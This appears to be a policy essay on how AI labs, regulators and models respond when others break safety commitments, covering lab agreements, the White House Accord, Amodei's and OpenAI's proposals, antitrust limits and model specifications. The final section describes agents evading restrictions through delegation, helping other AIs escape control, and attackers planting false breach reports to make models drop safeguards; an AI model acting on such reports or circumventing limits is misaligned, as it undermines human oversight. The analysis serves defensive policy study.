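The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that shared protection can depend on the total of everyone's efforts, on the weakest effort or on the best one. He illustrated the weakest-effort case with a low-lying island where each resident builds a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so raising the others does no good. Vaccine research is an example of the best-effort case, since one successful vaccine can protect people in countries that did no research.

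The amount of research a fund can support depends on the total paid into it. If labs A, B and C each owe $20 million a year and C stops paying, A and B can pay $30 million each and fund the same research. They could also split C's $20 million according to their size instead of equally. In Finley's account, a swimmer who can save two children as easily as another can save one should save two.

Stricter safeguards at A and B, by contrast, can make up for C's breach only if the breach is small. In the running example, the breach raises the total risk from 2.97 percent to 6.89 percent. If A and B halve their own risks to 0.5 percent each, the total falls only to about 5.95 percent. Even if they cut their risks to zero, C's 5 percent remains. If C's risk rose to just 2 percent, A and B could restore the original total by cutting theirs to about 0.5 percent each.

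A cannot supply the safeguards missing inside C. Finley describes a poisoned person who needs an antidote made from two ingredients, one held by Smith and the other by Jones. Smith won't part with his because he likes its colour. Jones offers hers immediately, but no amount of it works without Smith's. The person dies, but Finley doesn't blame Jones, because she was willing to do her part and urged Smith to do his. A and B are in a similar position if they run their own tests and press C to do the same.

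A and B can still reduce the consequences of C's breach by paying for defences such as better detection of new diseases, faster repair of software flaws and emergency plans for a model that escapes. To bring the total back to 2.97 percent, these defences would have to stop 80 percent of the catastrophes C would otherwise cause. If they worked equally well against catastrophes caused by A's and B's models, they would need to stop only about 57 percent of all catastrophes. That is a lot to expect of any defence, and defences may work much better against some dangers than others, since a stockpile of vaccines doesn't help against a cyberattack.

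A and B could also help C directly by giving it their monitoring software and lending engineers to install it. This could work well if C skipped the test because it couldn't afford it, but would do little if C wanted to save time. C can always refuse the help.

Extra effort can even do harm. Kugelberg and Stemplowska borrow an example in which one pill cures a patient's pain but causes nausea worse than the pain, and another pill prevents the nausea. If the second pill runs out, the patient shouldn't keep taking the first. Similarly, three labs, A, B and C, might agree to share tools that find software flaws and to keep them away from criminals. If C stops controlling who uses the tools, A and B should share fewer of them with C, even if they have promised to make up for C's failures.

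### Added burdens in current texts

The clearest example is Anthropic's recommendation that bases the level of security against theft on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. It applies to models that automate research and to models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological or chemical weapons.

The cost to A and B therefore depends on who stays outside. Suppose that protection against criminals costs each lab $50 million a year, and protection against an attacker as capable as C costs $200 million. If C leaves the regime, A and B each have to spend $150 million more. The extra $300 million stops C from stealing their models but doesn't make up for any of C's missing safeguards. It also gives C a commercial advantage by raising its rivals' costs.

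But the amount A and B must spend depends only on the strongest outsider. If a hostile state already forces them to spend $200 million each, C's departure adds nothing to their costs. States with capable intelligence services would probably be outside any agreement made only by companies, so adding another company might save little until governments joined too.

One advantage of this added burden over a promise to fill a fund is that C can't rely on A and B to do its work, since better security at A and B doesn't help C. Members also have a reason to recruit the strongest outsider. The danger is that they lower their guard against a member that secretly breaks the rules, because Anthropic's wording depends on whether a developer is subject to the regime, not on whether it complies. A regime would have to catch cheats fairly reliably before its members could safely stop guarding against each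 other. The standard is currently only a recommendation.

Anthropic accepts extra reporting and approval steps when it justifies going ahead on the grounds that it contributes only a small share of a high industry-wide risk. These steps require more explanation and scrutiny, but not stronger safeguards. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than an unsafe rival, but this adds no burden because it only limits how far OpenAI may relax its safeguards.

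Laws also require developers to report dangers, but usually only those involving their own models. California's SB 53, for example, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident involving one of their models, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These duties don't grow when a competitor skips its safety tests. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework seems to require the company to share defensive tools because a rival is unsafe. A duty to share existing tools would be a fairly small burden, and would direct the extra effort to where it can do some good.

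### How a promise to cover defaults can cause them

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen worried that a duty to make up for others' failures would tempt people to default. As Finley quotes him, someone could infer that "those with tenderer consciences than himself would make good the deficiency". Finley replies that the defaulter still acts wrongly, but doesn't say whether the temptation is real. Michael Ridge has argued that Cohen's worry isn't a good objection to the duty.

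The ten-party example shows the temptation. Suppose each unit in the fund is worth 1.2 units to every party, perhaps because it pays for defences that protect them all. A party that pays 10 gets back 12, so it does better by paying even if nobody else does. Without a promise to cover defaults, all ten pay and the fund gets 100.

Now suppose the parties promise to cover every default in full. The first party to stop paying saves 10 and loses nothing, because the other nine pay about 11.1 each and the fund still gets 100. If the others reason the same way, they drop out one by one until a single party pays all 100, which is still worthwhile because the fund is worth 120 to it.

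Capping payments at 15 stops the departures earlier but doesn't prevent them. The first three parties can leave without shrinking the fund. The fourth saves 14.3 by leaving and loses 12, because the fund falls from 100 to 90. A fifth would save 15 and lose 18, so it stays. Six parties end up paying 15 each for a fund of 90. If none had promised to cover for the others, ten would have paid 10 each for a fund of 100.

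This result holds only if the parties would pay without the promise. If each unit were worth only 0.3 to each party, paying 10 would bring back 3, and a selfish party would default with or without the promise. Covering for that party would make the fund larger. A promise to cover defaults is therefore most useful when a party can't pay or has firmly refused, and most harmful when a party is still deciding.

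If one country exceeds its fishing quota and the others catch less to protect the stock, they leave more fish for the country that broke the rule. That country then benefits from both its own breach and their restraint. Similarly, if A and B slowed AI development further to make up for C's speed, C would gain a larger lead without making its own models any safer.

Parties that comply may also give up. Finley describes a naval rescue programme that Italy began after a boat carrying about 500 migrants sank near the Italian island of Lampedusa in 2013, killing more than 300. People credit the programme with saving some 200,000 lives in a year. It was expensive, so Italy asked the rest of the European Union for help. The EU replaced it with a programme that critics say focused on border control instead of rescue. An agreement that relies on one conscientious party to do most of the work can fail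 when that party runs out of money or patience.

### Deposits, repayment and time limits

Making defaulters pay later reduces the temptation to default, but only if the charge is high enough to offset the chance of escaping it. Suppose a defaulter saves 10 units when the compliers promise to cover the full shortfall. If the compliers have a 50 percent chance of collecting from it, they must charge more than 20 units to leave it worse off on average. The US Superfund statute on contaminated land gives companies a similar right of recovery. The government can often make one polluter pay to clean up a whole site, and that company can then sue the other polluters for their shares. If the others are bankrupt, it may get nothing back.

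Deposits are safer because the money has already been paid in. Clearing houses, which guarantee trades in financial markets, require every member to post collateral and contribute to a common default fund. If a member can't pay its debts, the clearing house uses that member's money first and other members' contributions only later. Many clearing houses also cap how much more they can demand from the other members.

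Even so, deposits can be too small. In September 2018, a Norwegian trader who had bet on electricity prices defaulted at a Nasdaq clearing house in Stockholm. His losses exceeded his collateral by about €114 million, and the other members' contributions covered €107 million of this. If AI labs each deposited a year's payments to a research fund in advance, A and B would pay nothing extra until C's deposit ran out. But C would owe a deposit only if it joined, and the deposit might cover C's unpaid bills but not the damage from a catastrophe.

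Limiting how long the others cover for a defaulter reduces the temptation to default without requiring anyone to collect a debt. Suppose the ten parties each owe 10 units a year for five years. A party that never pays saves 50. If the cover lasts a year, the party loses 12 in each of the other four years, or 48 in total, so it still gains 2 by defaulting. If the cover lasts six months, it loses 54 and would do better by paying. Anthropic's commitments about competitors are also limited in cost and time.

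But the parties have to be willing to stop covering C's share when the deadline passes. A and B could probably tolerate a smaller research budget for a year, so C would have reason to believe they would stop paying its share. They could hardly stop watching for attacks by C's models, because they would be among the victims. For work like that, requiring a deposit is better than setting a deadline, and C should have to pay it before A and B come to depend on its contribution.

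## What AI companies' agreements and proposals say about breach

The safety agreements that AI companies have signed so far require no deposits and give no party a right to respond when another breaks its promise. In the autumn of 2026, company leaders proposed stronger arrangements, most of which rely on governments to deal with a developer that breaks the rules or never accepts them.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

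Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a few more joined later. The signatories included the leading American labs and a Chinese developer, Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

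The signatories agreed on no consequences for breaking these promises, and several companies that missed the Paris deadline faced nothing worse than criticism. The signatories also did not appoint anyone to decide whether a breach had occurred. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by not publishing detailed safety information when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and the dispute ended there.

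Each company set its own thresholds, so it could also avoid a breach by rewriting its framework. A rival that had relied on the old version had no grounds to complain under the text.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document from September 2026, has four layers. The first involves monitoring a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, including for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and hacking by the model itself. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee then check that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.

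The Accord sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, as National Law Review points out. It doesn't define who qualifies as an independent auditor, require companies to publish audit reports, or specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. In the running example, lab C's auditor could conclude that C's monitoring doesn't work, and labs A and B might never hear about it.

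A former official of CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, criticized the pact's wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. The official says any government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody could ever show that a company had violated a commitment worded that way. The pact uses "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

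According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the text ends by saying that the companies "are committed to doing this". That is closer to a promise, but it has no deadline, so a signatory without an auditor in 2028 could still claim to be working on it.

The signatories also wrote that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. This makes the Accord a set of parallel pledges to the public rather than an exchange of promises between companies. If C drops its audits, it breaks no duty to A and B, and they owe C no duties that they could suspend in response. The Accord also doesn't permit A and B to drop their own audits, since the signatories call the layers critical whether or not a law requires them.

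### When a broken pledge could count as deception

One view is that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, could treat a broken safety pledge as deception. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC has used it against companies that broke their own public promises, especially about privacy. In 2014, for example, Snapchat settled charges that it had misled users by promising that their messages would disappear.

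The FTC would have to show that a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to their decisions. The Accord helps somewhat, because its signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers confidence in the technology. But the word "should" is a weak basis for such a case. A specific claim in a safety framework, such as that the company tests every model before release, would be stronger.

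A company can often avoid a charge of deception by announcing a change before acting on it, since customers who have read the announcement aren't misled. The law therefore works best against a secret breach, such as C saying that it runs the monitoring test when it doesn't. It does nothing about a developer that made no promise.

The consequences would also be limited, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It can order the company to stop, and seek fines if the company violates the order. Such an order would bind only C and would not change A's or B's duties, so it would be an ordinary penalty, not an exception clause.

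### Amodei's three steps

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps: developers would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on standards and the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI promised to match it.

The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its commitments and would report incidents. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that they would have desks, access badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable. If every lab had such evaluators, A and B would be much more likely to learn of a breach by C. The companies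 would then have better evidence for triggering an exception clause, but they would still have to decide how to respond to it.

The first step has also been hard to carry out in full. Mowshowitz reports, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that labs have let evaluators in but not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract of that size gives Accenture a reason to avoid findings that would end it.

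Infobae objected that Anthropic was committing on its own only to being monitored, while any actual slowdown depended on others. Anthropic has since postponed a training run on its own, so the objection is now less accurate, but the second step still requires cooperation. The law firm Holland & Knight says that step could take the form of checkpoints. If a model showed a certain capability, such as breaking into software by itself at a set success rate, its developer would need specified safety certifications before going further. Companies could also limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI.

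Amodei proposes regulation as the way to deal with a developer that refuses to take part. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, he calls rules for all American frontier companies the most effective method because they cover companies unwilling to cooperate. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, since laws take time. Until a law passed, a company that stayed out would face little more than public pressure.

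### OpenAI's proposals for common limits

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in September for voluntary slowdowns until labs had shared safety standards. In his essay of 22 November, he proposed that developers commit not to cross common capability limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the proposal leaves open what the milestone is, how to measure it and who would verify it. The proposal also leaves enforcement unresolved.

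Without a common measure, the parties could not agree on whether someone had crossed the limit. Pachocki favours using perplexity alongside other measurements. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity, where lower numbers mean better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones and isn't proposing that range as the limit.

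These scores come from tests on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, so another lab cannot reproduce them. A neutral body could solve this by testing every lab's models on a secret dataset. A harder problem is that training after the first phase can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured in that phase. Lab C could stop at the limit, improve its model by other means, and claim that it had complied. Pachocki suggests combining several metrics, which would make the limit harder to evade but would also give the parties more to argue about.

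In its essay of 30 November, OpenAI repeated the main idea, arguing that shared standards are essential if progress is to continue without putting more cautious developers at a competitive disadvantage. That aim requires some response to a lab that ignores the standards, because the lab would otherwise gain an advantage over those developers. OpenAI proposes no response and does not say who would judge compliance, although it accepts that interpreting the standards will require judgement.

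OpenAI does make one promise there that has no exception for others' conduct. OpenAI would give up on superintelligence if building it meant people lost control of their future, and it thinks every frontier lab should be willing to say the same. The marginal-risk clause in its Preparedness Framework is compatible with this promise only if relaxed safeguards never put human control at risk. OpenAI could remove any doubt by adding that limit to the clause.

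### Turning the promises into law

On the same day, Amodei published an outline for American legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. In the running example, C's breach alone more than doubles the total risk, which supports his argument.

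His five principles are:

- risk assessments for internal training and use as well as for public release,
- mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders,
- evaluators with access like that of employees,
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model can help to improve later ones, and
- a link between the pace of development and progress on safeguards.

The government could block the training or deployment of a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without matching progress in safety. This power is much stronger than anything in OpenAI's proposals. It would apply to C whether or not C had signed anything, and it could stop the dangerous training run instead of punishing C afterwards.

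Amodei also wants to keep existing liability for harm. Passages quoted by Mowshowitz show that a company would remain responsible for harm caused by its lack of reasonable care, even if it had complied with the new law. Responsibility would depend on fault, so A would not have to pay for C's carelessness. But liability works badly for the largest disasters, because C can't pay more in damages than the whole company is worth.

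Companies can also evade a law. Mowshowitz supports risk reports but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game if they wanted to. He also notes that Anthropic already has one document for California's law and another for its own policy. Other critics think the proposal is too weak even if everyone obeys it. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*, wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Such a ban would need the same inspectors and the same power to stop a training run.

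### How the proposals treat China

A law in the United States doesn't bind a Chinese developer. Trump has argued that the danger of China catching up justifies lighter rules, which resembles a release clause applied to a whole country. Amodei proposed exclusion instead in November. Under his proposal, the United States would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off remote access to data centres. It would also protect model weights from theft and act against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. He argues that these measures would preserve the American lead, which would give companies room to be more careful. This depends on chip controls working better than they have so far.

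He also hopes for some agreement with China, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the levels he considers possible. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves, which he compares to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

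If he is right, a speed limit would also carry less risk from cheating than a pause would. Suppose a new generation of models normally takes six months to develop, and the limit stretches this to nine. If inspectors discover after six months that one party has been cheating, that party will have finished one generation and the other two-thirds of one, a lead of a third of a generation. Under a complete pause, the lead would be a whole generation. Each side could therefore accept a speed limit with less certainty that the other will comply.

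The advantage shrinks if AI systems speed up their own development. If the cheat's first generation takes six months and each later one takes two-thirds as long as the one before, the cheat finishes three generations in about 12.7 months. The complier finishes about 1.4 in that time. Inspectors would have to detect the breach before the gains began to compound.

Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, his disagreement with supporters of a pause is mainly about compliance, and better verification could change his mind. If he would not, breach is only a small part of the disagreement. Amodei also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, which suggests that he would object even to a pause that included everyone.

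Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a response in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* that called the September essay an attempt to exclude China from global AI governance. Amodei's chip controls would apply whether or not China accepted the safety rules, so an agreement would need to offer China some other benefit.

OpenAI's November essay accepts that countries compete to develop capable systems and calls for common standards among AI developers. It doesn't mention China or explain whether the standards would cover developers abroad.

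### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out an earlier scheme in more detail in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under this scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some research and development, and the other developers, once notified, pause related work too. They analyse the danger, put precautions in place, and resume only when they have met certain safety thresholds.

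When one lab breaches an ordinary safety rule, other labs have a reason to relax. Under this scheme, a failed test at A requires B and C to stop as well, so A falls less far behind if it reports the failure honestly. A still has some reason to hide it, because reporting it delays A and may reveal a useful capability to C. A lab that was waiting for new chips anyway could also abuse the scheme by reporting a doubtful failure to hold everyone up until the chips arrived.

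Alaga and Schuett considered four versions. If C kept working after A's model had failed, A and B would have different options under each:

| Version | Why C is supposed to pause | What A and B could do if it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Criticize C, or go back to work |
| Agreement among developers | A contract with A and B | Use whatever remedies the contract provides |
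| Shared auditor | Its agreement with the auditor | Ask the auditor to act against C |
| Legal requirement | The law | Report C to the regulator |

Only the last version covers a developer that never agreed to take part. The first version is close to current practice, since companies have publicly paused some work and hoped others would do the same. Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme was promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, above all the need to avoid violating competition law.

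### The draft treaty on superintelligence

MIRI's 2025 draft treaty is stricter because its drafters believe that a single project to build superintelligence could kill everyone. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI training and monitors large collections of chips. If one state trained beyond the limit, no extra care by the others could make up for it, so the drafters concentrated on stopping such a state.

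The draft allows "protective actions" against any state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, the parties should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy facilities by force. They would have to keep the action proportionate, try to limit harm to bystanders, and stop once the danger ended. The other parties would promise not to treat an action within these limits as aggression.

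A party may withdraw from the treaty on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and another party's breach could be such an event. During the notice period, the withdrawing party must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves, and it risks protective action if it refuses. Most treaties, by contrast, let a party escape its duties by withdrawing properly, as the United States did with the INF Treaty.

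The draft therefore treats breach, withdrawal and refusal to join almost alike. This fits its premise, since a dangerous model is equally dangerous whatever its builder has signed. But a treaty cannot bind a state that hasn't accepted it, so a state outside the treaty could still call an attack aggression. The UN Charter, which overrides other treaties, also forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorization. Without the Council's authorization, the parties would have to argue that a training run on another state's territory justified self-defence, which would stretch the term's usual meaning.

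The threat is also least credible against the states most able to build superintelligence. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so nobody is likely to bomb a data centre in either country. If inspectors mistook an ordinary workload for forbidden training, an agreement between labs might collapse, but under the treaty the mistake could start a war. Someone who accepts MIRI's view of the danger may still think this risk worth taking, but someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely could easily see an attack as more dangerous than the breach.

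### Limits from competition law

For American companies, an agreement on how to respond to a breach may itself be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, including price fixing and plain agreements to restrict output. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

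A pacing agreement could look like an agreement to restrict output, because rivals would agree to produce better models more slowly. If a court saw it as a plain restriction, its safety purpose would probably not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The legal risk therefore depends heavily on the form of the agreement. Holland & Knight distinguishes between companies promising to slow down together and companies promising to fund safety research jointly while each sets its own timetable. Labs A, B and C would be safer legally if they designed the monitoring test together but decided separately whether to train.

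Defenders of pacing can answer that courts usually reserve their strictest treatment for familiar practices, and this one is new. A limit attached to a real joint testing programme might instead be judged under the rule of reason. But a lab could not be sure of this before signing, and companies that lose private competition suits pay triple damages. If A and B sued C for breaking the agreement, C could also argue that the agreement was illegal and therefore unenforceable.

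A single company can generally choose whom it deals with, but companies that jointly refuse to deal with a rival may be running an illegal boycott. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers who refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The designers argued that the copying was wrong, but the Court did not accept this as an excuse for a private boycott. A and B would have the same problem if they cut off C for breaking a standard that A and B wrote.

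Two later cases help show when excluding a company is legally risky. In 1961 the Court allowed a heater manufacturer to sue after a gas industry association refused to approve its product and gas companies wouldn't supply gas for it. The manufacturer claimed that the tests weren't objective and that its competitors influenced them. In 1985 the Court was more lenient towards a purchasing cooperative that had expelled an office-supply retailer without a hearing. It held that such an expulsion isn't automatically illegal unless the cooperative has market power or controls something essential for competing. It would therefore be fairly safe to expel C from a discussion group, but riskier for suppliers to jointly deny it chips. Using an independent tester with published criteria would reduce that risk, as would letting each supplier decide for itself whether to sell to C.

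Even a conditional public promise carries some antitrust risk. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive told investors how its pricing would depend on what its only rival did. The FTC called this an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled. A lab that announces it will slow down if its rivals do makes a similar offer. The public safety purpose makes a case against it less likely, and Anthropic's commitments about competitors' safeguards concern risk rather than prices. A promise to delay a product carries more legal risk than a promise to match a safeguard.

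Competition law thus tends to favour the responses that do least for safety. If A and B respond to C's breach by going back to full speed, they compete more, which raises few legal problems, but if they jointly withhold something C needs, they may have to defend themselves in court. Spending more on their own safeguards is also legally safe, provided each decides on it alone.

### Safe harbours and government help

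Existing antitrust exemptions cover only part of a pacing agreement. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research, and companies that notify the government in time face only actual damages instead of triple damages. This could protect a shared monitoring project. But the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, such as a limit on training more capable models.

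Government encouragement alone doesn't make an agreement legal under antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had coordinated purchases to raise prices, and rejected their argument that federal officials had known and approved. President Trump's signature on the White House Accord therefore gives the companies no general immunity. They probably don't need it, since controls and audits at each company don't restrict output. Their promise to meet regularly would become riskier if they began discussing release dates or training schedules.

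Formal steps can do more:

- The Justice Department can review a planned agreement and state that it doesn't intend to challenge it. This doesn't stop private parties or states from suing.
- The Defense Production Act lets the government approve voluntary agreements and gives companies a defence in competition suits for what they do under them. Medical suppliers used it during the Covid-19 pandemic. But Congress designed this power largely to increase supply, so it fits badly with an agreement to slow down.
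- Congress can pass an exemption written for AI safety, or impose the limit itself. If a statute required every lab to pass the monitoring test, A, B and C would not have to agree on anything.

Companies may also lobby together for such a law, since American competition law generally protects joint petitions to the government.

In September, Amodei asked for a competition-law waiver so that labs could discuss joint limits on pace, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). ABC News reports that Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption before working on safety. Both can be right, because a lab can improve its own safeguards or admit evaluators without any agreement, while a joint limit on training needs legal protection. As of the start of December 2026, Congress does not appear to have exempted pacing agreements.

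The American Conservative objects that pacing would create a cartel and burden new companies with rules that only rich ones can afford. A broad antitrust exemption would increase that danger, because labs A and B could use a safety breach as a pretext for excluding their competitor C. A narrower exemption could cover only a published limit and a published response to breach, require an independent finding before anyone excluded C, and expire unless Congress renewed it. It would not cover agreements on prices or customers, so the labs could still be sued for those.

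## What a model should do when other systems or people break the rules

An AI agent that finds another agent breaking a rule may have to respond within seconds, in the middle of a task and with nobody watching, whereas a company that learns of a rival's breach can take weeks to consult its lawyers and board. The agent's developer therefore has to decide on the response beforehand and build it into the model specification and training.

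OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models that use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The Spec gives the most authority to its root rules, followed by OpenAI's messages to the model, operators (businesses that build products on the model) and then users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the previous one and found this order essentially unchanged. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) relies more on character and judgment, but sets a few limits that no instruction or argument can remove.

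Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. CNA reports that OpenAI accepts that its current models do not fully reflect the new Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements of intended behaviour. It found gaps of up to 20 percent between the published text, the models' answers and how the developers' own models judged those answers.

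### When another agent breaks the rules

Under both documents, a model's own limits stay the same even if an agent working alongside it ignores the limits on their task. The 2025 version of the Spec required a model that delegates work to ensure that its sub-agents, and their sub-agents in turn, keep to the same limits and obey requests to stop (OpenAI, 2025). According to Mowshowitz, the new version also forbids a model from getting around a restriction through delegation or other indirect means. Without that rule, a model that is not allowed to delete a file could ask a less careful agent to delete it.

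The model should also flag any evidence of misalignment or compromised oversight, which seems to include another agent's misconduct as well as its own. OpenAI doesn't seem to specify how strong the evidence must be, or what a model should do when a sub-agent ignores a request to stop.

Anthropic tells Claude to treat instructions from agents it doesn't work for as information rather than orders. Claude can be courteous to agents that behave well and suspicious of those that don't. It must not help other AI systems escape human control, and should report such behaviour to the people in charge even if they haven't asked.

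Anthropic explicitly applies these rules to copies of Claude. This is useful because a model might otherwise trust a copy's judgment as if it were its own. OpenAI doesn't appear to have a separate rule for copies. But its 2025 text gave no authority to the model's own earlier messages, so a copy's message would presumably have none either.

### When a user or an operator breaks them

When a user or operator asks for something forbidden, the model should not comply with that request. Under OpenAI's rules, the person's other instructions still apply unless they conflict with instructions of higher authority. Anthropic lets Claude stay wary for the rest of a conversation after a user reveals a harmful purpose, and trust an operator less the more harmful its instructions are. Claude still has some duties to users when an operator breaks the rules, such as giving basic safety information when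 someone's life is at risk and refusing to help the operator act illegally against its own users.

When a person breaks the rules, the model does not gain a duty to expose them. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec forbade models to enforce laws or morality, for example through whistleblowing or vigilantism, and the ban probably still applies. OpenAI itself uses automated monitoring to find violations and, after human review, may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

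Anthropic accepts that an AI could in principle be right to report severe human misconduct to outsiders without permission. It rules this out for now because it doesn't think Claude's judgment is good enough, mistakes could be very harmful, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. If the only person a model can reach is the one breaking the rules, the model can refuse to help but seems to have nobody to report the misconduct to.

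### When the developer acts outside its own processes

Anthropic says that if Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, or that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorisation, it should openly withdraw its help and become passive. The same applies if Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct through its official processes. Even then, Claude should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining and shutdown, because Anthropic doesn't want Claude's judgments about the people it works for to justify unsafe behaviour.

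OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec protects its rules by ranking instructions by authority, with root rules at the top. In one example, a message with OpenAI's own level of authority puts the model in a "safety testing mode" and tells it to ignore all safety policies. The model should still refuse a forbidden request, because no message can override a root rule. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing.

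But OpenAI writes the root rules in its Model Spec, and a model has to follow the version it was trained on. If a small group inside the company rewrote the Spec and retrained the model without authorisation, the new model might have no rule against helping them. OpenAI doesn't seem to address this. The duty to flag compromised oversight might apply, but only if it survived the retraining and the model could recognise what had happened.

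### Why a breach by others should not relax a safety rule

Neither company gives its models a release clause. The marginal-risk argument that labs make about their rivals is a much weaker defense of such a clause for a model than for a company. The argument is that one agent's restraint achieves little if other agents are already doing the damage.

A model usually learns about a breach from text, and whoever writes the text can lie. When real breaches are rare, most reports can be false, like most flags from the classifier that looks for hidden training runs. If models receive 90 true reports and 198 false ones from attackers and honest mistakes, only about 31 percent of the reports are true. A release clause would also give attackers a reason to send more false reports. If false reports rose to 990 and true reports stayed at 90, only about 8 percent would be true.

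OpenAI's rule that tool outputs and quoted text carry no authority stops an attacker from ordering a model to drop a safeguard. But it would protect less than it seems to if the model had a release clause, because the attacker could trigger the clause with false information instead of giving an order.

OpenAI's release clause requires the company to confirm a rival's breach rigorously, judge the effect on overall risk and tell the public. A model in the middle of a task could hardly do any of this, because it might see only a few files and messages and has no committee to check its reasoning.

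False reports are more dangerous when the agents are copies of one model, because the copies can all make the same mistake. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1 percent chance of believing a false report and breaking the rule. If the agents are identical and read the same report, there is a 0.1 percent chance that all 1,200 break the rule. If their errors are independent, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one does. A release clause can turn that one error into a general breach, because the agent's breach is real and releases every agent that sees it. If all the other agents would see it and then break the rule too, the chance of a general breach is about 70 percent.

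The sociologist Mark Granovetter described a similar chain in 1978. In his example, 100 people are in a square. One will riot unprompted, another after seeing one person riot, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. But if the person who needed to see one rioter needs to see two instead, only the first person riots. A release clause gives every agent a low threshold, while an agent with an unconditional rule never joins, however many others have.

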